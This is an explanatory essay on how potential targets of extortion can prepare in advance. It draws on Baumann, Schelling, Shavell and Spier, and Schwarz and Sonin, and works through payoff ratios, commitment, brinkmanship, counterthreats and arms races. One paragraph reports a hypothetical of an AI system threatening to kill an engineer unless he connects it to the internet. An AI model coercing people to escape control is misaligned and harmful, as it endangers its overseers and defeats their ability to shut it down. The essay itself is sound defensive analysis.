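# How a potential target of extortion can prepare before any threat is made

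## What extortion is and why the target should act first

Extortion is threatening to leave someone worse off than they would otherwise be unless they hand something over. The agent who makes the threat is the threatener, and the agent who receives it is the target. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs make money by extortion, and governments sometimes extort one another. Once a demand arrives, the target can only give in or refuse. A target who expects a threat can act before anyone makes one and change the situation that a threatener would face.

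Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

The moves come in a fixed order. Alice decides whether to threaten and how much to demand. Bob pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice presses the button or leaves it alone. The money can end up in three ways:

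| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing gets Alice nothing and costs her $500, so she will not press if she cares only about money. If Bob works this out, he refuses, and if Alice expects him to work it out, she never makes the threat. The extortion succeeds only when Bob has some reason to think she would press anyway. He then pays, because paying leaves him with $9,000 and refusing would leave him with nothing.

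### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Baumann distinguishes extortion from trade and retaliation by comparing each with a "default option", which he tentatively describes as what an agent would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. In a trade, the agents change what they do so that both end up better off than the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless the other hands over money, time or some other resource. Carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but only in response to a harmful or uncooperative act. For example, Bob is preparing to retaliate if he warns Alice that he will destroy some of her money if she commits such an act.

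The default is needed to distinguish extortion from bargaining because, as Baumann points out, the two have the same payoff structure. Suppose there is no button, but a flood is about to ruin $10,000 worth of Bob's goods. Alice owns the only pump in town, which will cost her $500 in storage if Bob does not rent it, and she asks $1,000. If Bob rents the pump, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he does not, she ends with $9,500 and he with nothing. These are the same figures as before, but nobody would call Alice an extortionist. The difference is that the flood would have ruined Bob even without her, whereas nothing threatened his money in the earlier example until she brought out the button.

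A post on the Alignment Forum, *extortion and trade negotiations*, turns this into a set of conditions:

- The target's surrender must be the threatener's best outcome.
- Surrender must leave the target worse off than the default.
- Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either backing down or never having threatened.
- The carried-out threat must leave the target worse off than the default.

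Alice's button meets all four conditions. The last condition does the most to distinguish extortion from ordinary negotiation, in which people often threaten each other, if only with walking away. A seller who walks away leaves the buyer no worse off than if they had never negotiated.

All this assumes that the parties agree on the default, but often they don't. According to the same post, the Americans in the Cuban missile crisis took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet Union assumed that any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When a firm wants to cut wages, the union can treat the old wages as the default, and the managers can answer that the default is a profitable company. Negotiators spend much of their effort trying to shift the default. A negotiator who says "I'm fine with this, but my president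 is crazy" is presenting a threat as something that will happen by itself.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a threat and an offer have the same logical form: I will do this if, and only if, you do that. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a drug company with a cure to sell. Telling them apart requires a baseline, and Kiener's *Coercion* describes two that Robert Nozick distinguished in 1969: the statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, and the moral baseline, which is what morality requires. The two give different answers in Nozick's best-known case, where a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the slave is normally beaten, but a threat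 by the moral baseline, because the owner ought not to beat him at all.

Nozick's answer was to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, which gives the right result for the slave. But preferences are an unreliable test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a later proposal to let them settle every case, and objects that electricity customers would prefer not to pay, so a company's warning to cut off those who don't would count as coercive. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means asking whether it would violate her rights. This test works well for the slave and the electricity bill, but less well for Cuba or the wage dispute, where the parties also disagree about rights.

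Baumann suggests a more practical standard, under which the important question may be whether the average agent does better or worse because a given kind of threat exists. For example, laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are technically extortion when applied to a pure egoist, who would otherwise walk past, but most people gain from living under such laws.

A rival definition does not use a default. It classes an offer as extortion if the target could reasonably wish she had visibly committed in advance to rejecting it, and the person making the offer knows this. Alice's threat to Bob is extortion under this definition. If Alice had known that he would never pay, she would have had no reason to threaten him, and he would have kept his $10,000. The offer to rent him a pump during the flood is not extortion, because a commitment never to rent one would have ruined him.

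This definition is too broad. A house buyer facing a price of $19,000 might wish she had committed to paying no more than $16,000, but that does not make the seller an extortionist. We can exclude this case by asking whether the target would gain from a reputation for refusing every deal of that kind, whatever the price. The buyer would not, because she would end up without a house. A harder case to exclude is a flatmate who has always done all the cleaning and now says she will stop unless the other does half. The idle flatmate might wish he had sworn never to clean, but few people would say she is extorting him. The definition doesn't account for who was entitled to what, which the disputed default was meant to establish. It is still useful to someone deciding how to prepare, because it focuses on whether she would be better off if others knew she would refuse.

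### Credibility and commitment

A threat, counterthreat or refusal is credible when the other side has reason to expect that whoever makes it will act on it. If Bob has studied Alice's payoffs, her words alone will not make her threat credible to him. She needs a commitment, which is a step taken now that makes a later choice unavoidable or penalizes her for reversing it. She might hire an agent who loses his fee if he fails to press the button, or let it be known that her standing with future victims depends on pressing it.

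The economist Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why an extortionist's threat depends on commitment. The extortionist threatens to do something he will not want to do when the time comes, so he must somehow commit himself to doing it. By contrast, someone who threatens to fight if attacked may only be saying what he will want to do anyway.

Schelling illustrates commitment with a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, with a forfeit of $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which exceeds the house's value to him. If the seller sees the bet and believes in it, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making every outcome in which he pays more than $16,000 worse for himself.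 In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he thought of the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work in the foreign-aid negotiations of the Marshall Plan.

Commitments of this kind can fail. The seller might find the third party and pay him a small sum to cancel the bet. And if the other side never hears of a commitment, or does not understand it, whoever made it has given up flexibility for nothing.

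Both Alice and Bob can use the device, so timing matters. If Alice binds herself first and Bob knows it, he chooses between $9,000 and nothing. If Bob binds himself first and Alice knows it, she can gain nothing by threatening him and would lose $500 by carrying out the threat. If both bind themselves without knowing the other has, Alice presses the button and both get their worst outcome.

### Why much of the game comes before the threat

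According to Schelling, a target can show obstinacy, put herself out of reach or share the risk with others, but she must do so before the threatener commits himself. Once he has made a committed threat, disbelieving it won't help her. In one of his examples, the police carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase. If an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, he has nothing left to concede and the driver gains nothing by threatening him, but the officer loses this protection if he talks first.

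The same reasoning applies to what a target can discuss. Schelling imagines two countries negotiating their tariffs on cheese and cars, where one wants to threaten a purely punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss any other goods, the first country has nobody to make the threat to. He compares this with kidnapping, in which the kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot reach the victim's family. This is also risky, because if the threatener is not persuaded and commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

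Baumann adds that a potential target has an incentive to start reducing future extortion long before it happens, because it can only harm her. By contrast, she will try to attract future trade, because she can always decline it and it benefits her on the whole. A merchant, for example, wants to be easy for customers to find but unappealing to extortionists. Baumann therefore thinks that a large part of the extortion "game" takes place before any threat.

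In Baumann's more speculative example, an AI system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world some other way. Baumann suspects that most people would give in if they had not prepared. An engineer who has made sure beforehand that he can deactivate the system is in a stronger position, but he is still not safe, because someone might restart the system later and its successor might carry out the threat.

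Baumann attaches two conditions to the case for acting early. The threat must be somewhat predictable, and preparing for it must not mean giving up too much in other opportunities. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since a bank can prepare for robbers without knowing who they will be. The second depends on the amounts at stake. Suppose Bob sees a one-in-ten chance of a single demand for $1,000, which he would pay. His expected loss is $100, so a $300 defence is not worth buying even if it works perfectly. But Baumann stresses that giving in tends to attract further threats. If paying once would bring four more demands of the same size, the expected loss rises to $500 and the defence is worth buying. How tempting a target Bob is depends on his and Alice's possible gains and losses, which Baumann compares using three ratios.

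Baumann lists five preparations that a potential target might make:

- She can acquire strong counterthreats, meaning ways to harm potential threateners in reply, so that they expect to lose by threatening her.
- She can spread opposition to extortion among other agents, or form a coalition with them to punish anyone who tries it.
- Her wealth can take forms that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge, in place of money and other flexible resources.
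- By being cooperative towards others in general, she can make sure that anyone who threatens her gives up valuable future trade.
- Finally, she can do research on extortion to find out which defences work best.

Much has been written about two other measures. A target can keep backups of whatever a threatener might destroy or lock away, so that a threat does less harm if it is carried out. She can also commit in advance to refusing, for instance by promising publicly never to pay.

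## Measuring how exposed you are

Baumann defines his three ratios in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. For Alice's threat to Bob, they work out as follows:

- **Gain ratio (r1):** what the threatener gains if the target gives in, divided by what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. Alice would gain $1,000 and pressing costs her $500, so r1 = 1,000/500 = 2.
- **Refusal ratio (r2):** what giving in costs the target, divided by the further loss she suffers if she refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Paying costs Bob $1,000, and a refusal could cost him his other $9,000 too, so r2 = 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
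- **Harm ratio (t):** the harm a carried-out threat does to the target, divided by its cost to the threatener. Alice spends $500 to destroy $10,000, so t = 10,000/500 = 20.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1. Alice's threat easily meets all three conditions. He offers this as an unproven heuristic, but gives examples in which failing just one condition seems to make the threat ineffective. If the button cost Alice $5,000 to press, r1 would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, r2 would rise to 9, and Bob might as well refuse. If the button destroyed all of her own money along with his, t would be 1.

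His real-world example is the cold war, in which neither side could sensibly demand money under threat of a nuclear strike. He attributes this to a low r1, because the other side would strike back, and describes t as large. But r1 and t have the same denominator. If retaliation counts as part of what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, it lowers t as well, to around 1 when each side can destroy the other.

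### The odds behind the ratios

The gain ratio determines how confident a threatener needs to be. Suppose Alice always presses the button when Bob refuses, and call the chance that he pays p. On average, her threat brings in p × $1,000 and costs her (1 − p) × $500. She profits when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 500.

Dividing both sides by 500 gives 2p > 1 − p, so p must be above one third. The same steps work for any gain ratio r1 and give p > 1/(1 + r1). The right-hand side is the break-even probability, and a threat is profitable if the target's chance of giving in is higher than that. When r1 is 1, the break-even probability is one half, so Baumann's condition on r1 means that the threatener can profit at even odds. Extortion can still be profitable when r1 is below 1. If the button cost $5,000, Alice would need an 83% chance of being paid, and some targets are that likely to pay.

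The target can similarly use the refusal ratio, r2, to decide whether to pay. If the chance that Alice presses after a refusal is q, refusing costs Bob q × $10,000 on average, while paying costs him $1,000, so he does better to pay if q is above 10%. In general, the target does better to pay if q is above r2/(1 + r2), which is again one half when r2 is 1. Bob's r2 of 0.11 leaves him exposed because paying can be his better option even when Alice is probably bluffing.

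This treats the demand as the only one Bob will ever face. With the four further demands considered earlier, giving in would cost him $5,000 and r2 would rise to 1. He should then refuse unless he thinks Alice is more likely than not to press.

The break-even probability also assumes that Alice always carries out a refused threat. If she does so with probability q, she loses less on average from refusals and needs only p > q/(q + r1). A threatener who follows through one time in ten could profit with a 5% chance of being paid. A pure bluffer loses nothing when Bob refuses, so any chance of payment is enough for her.

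Bluffing is no longer free if making a threat has a cost. Baumann points out that societies impose one by treating extortion as a crime. Suppose the law costs Alice $300 on average each time she threatens someone, whether or not her target pays. Her gain falls to $700 and her loss rises to $800, so r1 drops from 2 to 0.875 and the break-even probability rises from 33% to 53%. Even if she never meant to carry out the threat, she would need a 30% chance of being paid to break even.

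### What the threatener can choose

Bob can't calculate r1 and r2 until he knows the demand, and Alice chooses the demand. The harm and its cost stay the same in each row below:

| Alice demands | r1 | Chance of payment she needs | r2 | Bob should pay if the chance of her pressing is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| $500 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 5% |
| $1,000 | 2 | 33% | 0.11 | 10% |
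| $5,000 | 10 | 9% | 1 | 50% |
| $9,000 | 18 | 5% | 9 | 90% |

Bob can easily accept a demand of $10, but $10 is hardly worth a $500 risk to Alice. Every demand between $500 and $5,000 meets Baumann's conditions. Someone preparing for threats should therefore look for the whole range of demands that would work, from the threatener's cost up to half the harm she can do.

The harm ratio, t, is 20 in every row because it doesn't depend on the demand, so it is useful before any threat exists. It also limits r1. Bob would never knowingly pay more than he stands to lose, so when the payment is money that both value equally, Alice's gain can't exceed the harm and r1 can't exceed t. If t is 1 or less, no demand Bob would accept can raise r1 above 1. Once he knows the demand, however, t adds little. In a pure money case, any threat with r1 above 1 and r2 below 1 has a harm ratio above 2.

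The harm ratio, t, is harder to interpret when the losses aren't all financial. Each of the other two ratios compares amounts for the same person, Alice's gains with her losses or Bob's losses with each other, so the unit of measurement cancels out. But t divides Bob's harm by Alice's cost. If she threatens to burn his family photographs, t depends on how we weigh his grief against her $500 cost, and there is no agreed way to do that.

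Alice may also be able to choose how much harm to threaten. Baumann notes that a bigger threat lowers r2, which helps her, but also lowers r1 because it costs more, while t stays the same. Suppose every dollar she spends destroys $20 of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000. Threatening to destroy only $4,000 would cost her $200. Her r1 would be 5, so she would need a 17% chance of payment, down from 33%. But r2 would be 0.33, so Bob would pay only if he thought she was more than 25% likely to carry out the threat, up from 10%. She therefore won't necessarily make the largest threat she can. Baumann leaves how threateners would choose to further research.

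All these figures depend on what each side knows about the other. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and sell the key, but according to *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023), they are unlikely to be able to predict accurately what the victim would pay. Baumann suggests that targets could exploit this by hiding or misrepresenting their values. If Alice wrongly believes that Bob treasures his car, and spends her $500 on a threat to wreck it, he may stand to lose only $3,000. His r2 is then 0.5 and her t is 6. (Baumann writes that hiding values lowers r2, but by his own formula a less harmful threat raises it, which is what the target wants.) This is risky because Alice acts on the ratios she believes in, so she may threaten the car because she overrates its value to Bob, and wreck it when he refuses.

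### Whether the threatener would follow through

Baumann also does not say how credibility fits with the ratios, although Bob's decision depends on the chance that Alice would press. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, or to holding back if the target pays. They assume she can carry it out only once.

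If carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist money, she gets nothing, just as Alice gets nothing from a Bob who has worked out her payoffs. Unlimited time to repeat her demand doesn't help, because carrying out the threat uses it up. No later payment could then make up for the $500 it costs her, and she would face the same choice every month. The result doesn't depend on the size of the cost, so a threat with a gain ratio of 1,000 would fail just as Alice's does.

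Things change if the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat. Suppose one of Bob's rivals will reward Alice for ruining him, leaving her $500 ahead if she presses. The gain ratio no longer makes sense because she has no cost, and under the conditions given earlier this isn't strictly extortion. Her threat is now believable, but Bob has a new reason not to pay, because she will still want to press after taking his money.

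If both know that their dealings end in December, she will press that month no matter what he has paid, so he pays nothing in December. With no December payment to wait for, she would press in November, so he pays nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so she presses at once and he never pays.

If there is no fixed end, Bob can keep Alice waiting by paying a little at a time. A set of lecture slides, *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), works out the amounts for a model of this kind. If a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today to both of them, payments of $50 a month for ever are worth $50/(1 − 0.9) = $500, just enough to stop her from pressing. Bob would pay up to $1,000 a month, which is worth the $10,000 he would otherwise lose. Any payment in between can last if both expect one missed payment to end the arrangement. But the model also has an equilibrium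 (a pair of strategies that neither would change alone) in which he pays nothing and she presses immediately.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, find that only the lowest payment lasts if the target has to change payments gradually. Alice, the extorter, would be foolish to press her threat while Bob pays her more than $50 a month, so he can gradually reduce a higher payment to that amount. Schwarz and Sonin also mention medieval cities that bought peace with yearly contributions to stronger neighbours. Such payments can stop keeping the peace if each one makes the neighbour stronger and its demands grow. A city that fears very large losses may then do better to fight at once.

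Shavell and Spier's result for costly threats rests on narrow assumptions, so it offers a target limited reassurance. A gang with many victims may carry out a costly threat against one of them to frighten the rest. People also carry out threats out of anger or pride. Under the usual test, a threat's credibility depends only on whether following through is in the threatener's interest, but *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which the threatener's beliefs matter too. A threatener may also be able to replace one costly act with a series of smaller ones.

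### Threats in small steps

Schwarz and Sonin add an option to the game that lets the threatener take a visible step that might cause a disaster for both sides but probably won't. They call this brinkmanship and compare it to shooting over someone's head.

Suppose Alice's button works only 5% of the time. If it works, she loses $500 and Bob loses everything. If it fails, nothing happens, but Bob sees that she pressed it. He has been paying her $50 a month, and one month he stops. Both expect that if she does nothing, he will never pay again. If she presses, there is a 95% chance that the button fails and Bob resumes payments worth $500 to her, and a 5% chance that it works and she loses $500. Her average gain of $475 outweighs her average loss of $25, so she presses.

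Bob knows that skipping a payment would save him $50 but expose him to a 5% chance of losing $10,000, so he keeps paying. If Alice can keep pressing him while he refuses to pay, she can demand far more. Schwarz and Sonin show that the threatener may be able to extract almost as much as the target would lose in the disaster.

Alice's threat works because pressing the button now can protect payments to her. For such a threat to work, the chance that pressing does no harm, multiplied by the value of the payments it protects, must be at least the chance of disaster multiplied by the threatener's own loss. If the button always works, pressing it is never harmless, so Shavell and Spier's result applies, and a threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out gets nothing.

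The condition also shows where Baumann's rule of thumb can make a target seem safer than he is. If we count all the protected payments as Alice's gain, r1 has to be at least as large as the odds of disaster. At a 5% risk those odds are 1 to 19, so an r1 of about 0.05 is enough. If the button cost Alice $5,000, payments worth $500 would give an r1 of only 0.1, but that is still above 0.05, so the button's cost would not protect Bob.

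Schwarz and Sonin use the historical case of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who refused an order to return home. He held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and he demanded money and permission to stay. Publishing all the letters would have made him hated in both countries, so the French crown found his demands ridiculous. He then published a pamphlet of small extracts and vague hints. Each hint risked alerting the English, who might have tried to steal the rest. France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

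D'Eon could do harm a little at a time, and Schwarz and Sonin argue that this ability matters more than the total harm a threatener can do. They think a country with conventional bombers may be able to extract more from a weaker neighbour than one with only a nuclear bomb. Likewise, a manager who can impose small penalties has more power over a worker than one who can only fire him.

The mechanism fails if the threatener can do harm only a fixed number of times. She then gets nothing, because the last act would protect no future payments, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier act, as it did with December. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the target never pays and the threatener never acts, and others in which the threatener takes a dangerous step every few years. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that the IRA's occasional attacks and Britain's slow concessions fit this last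 pattern. The payoffs alone don't determine which pattern two parties will follow. Much depends on what each expects of the other, which a potential target can try to influence in advance.

### Threats that bind the threatener

A threatener who can make a fully binding commitment doesn't need small steps. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies commitments of the form "if you do this, I will do that", which nobody can break and which the players make in a known order. One of its examples can easily be read as extortion. If the target keeps her goods and the threatener leaves her alone, each gets 2. If she keeps them and he attacks, each gets 0. If she hands them over and he leaves her alone, she gets 1 and he gets 3.

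Without commitments, the target keeps her goods, because the extortionist would get 2 by leaving her alone and 0 by attacking. But if he first commits to attack if she keeps them and to leave her alone if she hands them over, she would get 0 by keeping them and 1 by handing them over, so she hands them over.

Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best binding threat in any two-player game. The threatener starts with the outcome he would like most. For everything else the target might do, he picks the reply that leaves her worst off. If none of those alternatives is better for her than going along with him, he has found his threat. Otherwise he tries his next favourite outcome. A potential target can run the procedure on herself to find the worst threat she might face. For Bob, that is a demand of nearly $10,000, well above the $5,000 at which r2 reaches 1, because he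 would be certain that Alice would press.

They also prove that with two players and commitments of this kind, committing first never leaves a player worse off than committing second. This supports Bob's case for binding himself early, provided Alice learns of it. The result doesn't always hold with three players. In one of their games, two players with identical preferences get 1 each if the weaker one commits first, but 2 each if the stronger one commits first and the weaker one last.

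Whether an ally can protect you also depends on who commits first. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a third agent who can cancel a threat by committing, before anyone else, to punish the threatener for making it. If the third agent can commit only after the others, the threatener can go ahead with the threat anyway.

A binding threat can involve rewarding someone else instead of punishing the target. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of threat in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*. Say Bob and Carol run competing shops, and Alice tells Bob that unless he pays her, she will pay Carol to cut her prices. Suppose the cut would cost Carol $300 whatever Bob did, and would cost Bob $2,000. Alice then needs to promise Carol just over $300 and can ask Bob for almost $2,000. Once Bob had refused, she would have no reason to pay Carol,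 so the analysis requires that she be bound to do it. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could bind her.

Smart contracts can also reassure a target that paying will end the extortion. In the Ethereum case, an attacker who has stolen the keys to a victim's deposit on the network can trigger a penalty that destroys part of it. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* describes a contract that pays the ransom only if the attacker releases the deposit, a public and irreversible step. The victim then has good reason to make a single payment, which removes one of the obstacles that Shavell and Spier's threatener faced.

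### Checking your own case

A potential target can go through these steps before anyone threatens her. Rough figures are enough, since a harm ratio of 15 calls for much the same response as one of 20.

1. List what you could hand over and estimate what each item would be worth to someone else. A house deed and a cash balance of equal value to you may be very different prizes.
2. List what others could damage, how much you would lose, and what the damage would cost them. Include harm they could pay somebody else to do.
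3. Look for demands that cost you less than half the harm and are worth more to the threatener than carrying out the threat would cost. If there are none, the rule of thumb counts you as fairly safe from a single, all-or-nothing threat.
4. Ask whether the threatener would carry out the threat after a refusal. She might gain from doing so, have a reputation to protect, or have bound herself already.
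5. Check whether she could do the harm in small amounts, or take small risks of it, again and again. If so, don't rely on a low r1.
6. Ask what would stop her from coming back after you paid. If nothing would, add the later demands to the cost of giving in.
7. Estimate how likely you would be to pay, and compare this with the break-even probability. Then repeat the estimate using what a stranger would believe about you, because that is the figure a threatener will use.

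The results show which preparations are likely to help. Baumann links counterthreats, coalitions and resources that a threatener can't use to a lower r1. The other effects in the table follow from the definitions.

| Preparation | What it changes | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a counterthreat | Adds to the threatener's losses | Lowers r1 and t |
| Forming a coalition | Adds punishment by others | Lowers r1 and t |
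| Holding resources a threatener can't use | Reduces what she can gain | Lowers r1 |
| Keeping backups | Reduces the harm of a carried-out threat | Raises r2 and lowers t |
| Being cooperative towards others | Makes a threatener give up future trade | Lowers r1 and t |
| Committing in advance to refuse | Makes payment less likely | Pushes the chance of payment below the break-even probability; a forfeit for paying also raises r2 |
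| Doing research on extortion | Improves the estimates and the choice of defences | No direct effect |

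## Preparing a counterthreat

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. Suppose Bob is certain to press it if Alice presses hers, and she knows this. Carrying out her threat now costs her $2,500. It costs Bob $11,000, which would leave him $1,000 in debt. If she still demands $1,000, the figures change like this:

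| | Without Bob's button | With Bob's button |
|---|---|---|
| Gain ratio (r1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of payment Alice needs | 33% | 71% |
| Harm ratio (t) | 20 | 4.4 |
| Refusal ratio (r2) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Bob should pay if the chance of her pressing is above | 10% | 9% |

Alice's threat now has a much worse expected payoff. She also finds it harder to commit to carrying it out. A $600 forfeit for backing down was enough before, but she now needs one of more than $2,500.

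The refusal ratio, r2, falls, which is the wrong direction for Bob. Refusing now exposes him to the cost of using his own button as well as the cost of Alice's, so paying becomes slightly more attractive. The fall is small because his button costs him little to use. If using it cost him $5,000, r2 would fall to 0.07.

Alice can respond by asking for more. A demand of $5,000 gives her an r1 of 2 again, although Bob would pay that much only if he thought she was more than 45% likely to press. The counterthreat shifts the range of demands that meet Baumann's conditions from between $500 and $5,000 to between $2,500 and $5,500. A moderate counterthreat therefore protects Bob from petty extortion but leaves him open to larger demands. To leave Alice with no workable demand, his button would have to destroy $5,000 of her money while still costing him $1,000. A button that cost Bob more than twice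 what it cost Alice would widen her range.

All this depends on Alice having something to lose and on Bob being able to reach her. He can do little to a ransomware gang whose members he can't identify. Baumann discusses terrorists who demand a ransom for an American journalist. They may have more to lose by killing her than it seems, because the United States could single out their group for attack. Baumann also suggests that it could be valuable to keep all agents vulnerable enough for retaliation to deter them.

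### When to retaliate

Bob can retaliate when Alice carries out her threat or as soon as she makes it. If he presses his button at every threat, whether or not he then pays, Alice loses $2,000 by making one. Even if she were certain to get the $1,000 she demands, she would end up $1,000 worse off. Like the legal penalty considered earlier, this policy also deters a pure bluffer, who would never face retaliation if Bob waited for the threat to be carried out.

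But retaliating against threats themselves is expensive. Each threat costs Bob $1,000, even an empty one, so ten bluffs would cost him everything he has. If his button works only once, pressing it also uses up his deterrent, and pressing Alice's button will again cost her only $500. Threats are also much harder to identify than carried-out harm. Threateners often speak in hints, and if Bob mistakes an innocent remark for a threat, he starts the fight himself.

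A target can penalize both threats and harm, using a penalty that is easy to impose for threats and a heavier one for harm. Bob might promise to publish every demand he receives and report it to the police, but press his button only if someone carries out a threat. The promise to publish is believable because he loses little by keeping it. He can also build a track record by keeping it each time.

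### Making the counterthreat believable

Once Alice has pressed her button, Bob would go $1,000 into debt by pressing his own and would recover nothing, so his counterthreat has the same weakness as her original threat. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* describes this as a flaw in older thinking about nuclear war, which assumed that governments were rational when others deterred them but irrational when they threatened mutual destruction.

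One remedy is for Bob to make retaliation automatic by connecting the two buttons so that pressing Alice's sets off his. The threat is credible if Alice can inspect the connection and see that Bob can't cut it. The drawback is that if Alice's button is pressed by accident, Bob's goes off too, and neither of them can stop it.

If Bob decides for himself whether to retaliate, he can forgive accidents, but Alice needs some other reason to believe him. He might have a reputation to protect among other potential threateners, or be known for his temper. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to counterthreats than to extortion, because counterthreats are a form of retaliation. Bob's retaliation doesn't need to be certain. If Alice puts the chance at 25%, pressing costs her $1,000 on average, which brings r1 down to 1. At 50%, r1 is 0.67 and she needs a 60% chance of payment.

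Bob can use the same arithmetic to decide how much harm to prepare. Suppose he could choose a ruinous button that destroyed $8,000 of Alice's money and $8,000 of his. If she thinks he is 10% likely to use it, it adds $800 to her expected loss. The $2,000 button adds $1,600 if she thinks he is 80% likely to use it, so the smaller button deters her more. A proportionate counterthreat is credible because the target of extortion would lose little by using it. A ruinous one is credible only if it triggers automatically or the stakes are so high that the target would plausibly accept ruin.

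Ruinous counterthreats are particularly weak against a threatener who works in small steps. If Alice takes $50 at a time, she can reasonably doubt that Bob will spend $8,000 to punish any one theft, so he needs small replies as well as large ones. A target who can't maintain a full range of replies alone may be able to do so jointly with others, as the members of the European Union do with its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

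Bob also has to decide how much to reveal about his button. It can't deter Alice if she doesn't know about it, but if she knows where it is, she may steal it or cut its wires. The usual compromise is to prove that the counterthreat exists and works while keeping its location secret.

A fully secret counterthreat can still protect people as a group. If one in four people in Bob's position owned such a button and Alice couldn't tell who did, pressing hers would cost her $1,000 on average. Her r1 would fall to 1 against all of them, including the three in four without one.

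### How preparation can lead to a fight

Baumann warns that counterthreats may look the same as preparations to threaten others, and that being willing to use them may escalate a conflict. The escalation can happen in stages, even if nobody wants to extort anyone.

The problem starts when Alice sees the button Bob bought to protect himself. She sees only that he can now destroy $2,000 of her money. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to make itself safer leave the other less safe. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Bob's button looks the same whether he means to use it for defence or attack.

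Alice may then arm herself further, and a few aggressive people can be enough to set off a general arms race. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled this in 2004. In their model, almost everyone would prefer that nobody armed, but each would want weapons if the other side had them. Suppose one merchant in twenty buys a button whatever anyone else does. The most nervous of the others buy one because of that 5% risk. This raises the share of armed merchants to perhaps 8%, which alarms the next most nervous, and so on. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for everyone to arm. Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely if people who would arm regardless are rare enough.

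If both sides are armed, each may consider striking first. Thomas Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

The danger is greatest when the first button pressed disables the other. In that case, striking would cost Alice $500 and being struck would cost her $2,000, so she does better to strike once she thinks Bob is more than 25% likely to do it. Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $10,000, so his threshold is 10%. Before Bob had a button, Alice had nothing to fear from him, and he couldn't have acted on his own fear. Now she has to consider whether he is nervous enough to strike first, and he has to consider whether she thinks he is.

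Bob can remove much of this danger by building a button that survives an attack. Alice then can't avoid his retaliation by pressing first.

In the last stage, a threat is carried out. If Alice has committed to pressing her button when Bob refuses, and Bob has committed to refusing and retaliating, Alice ends with $7,500 and Bob owes $1,000. Together they have lost $13,500, $3,000 more than if Bob had never bought a button. In *Modeling threats and promises*, their study of the Munich crisis of 1938, Zagare and Kilgour find that a peaceful equilibrium always exists when the two sides are unsure of each other's preferences, but that all-out conflict is also possible.

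The extra damage is a modest objection to Bob's button. It raises his worst loss from $10,000 to $11,000, so the button helps him if it cuts the chance of that loss by more than one eleventh. The more serious worry is that the button could cause a fight that would not otherwise have happened, which would cost him the whole $11,000.

### An experiment on striking first

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested whether fear alone makes people attack. They gave each of two players 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, made the other player lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed within 60 seconds, both kept all their money. Pressing could never earn a player money, so the only reasons to press were fear of the other player or a wish to end up with more than them.

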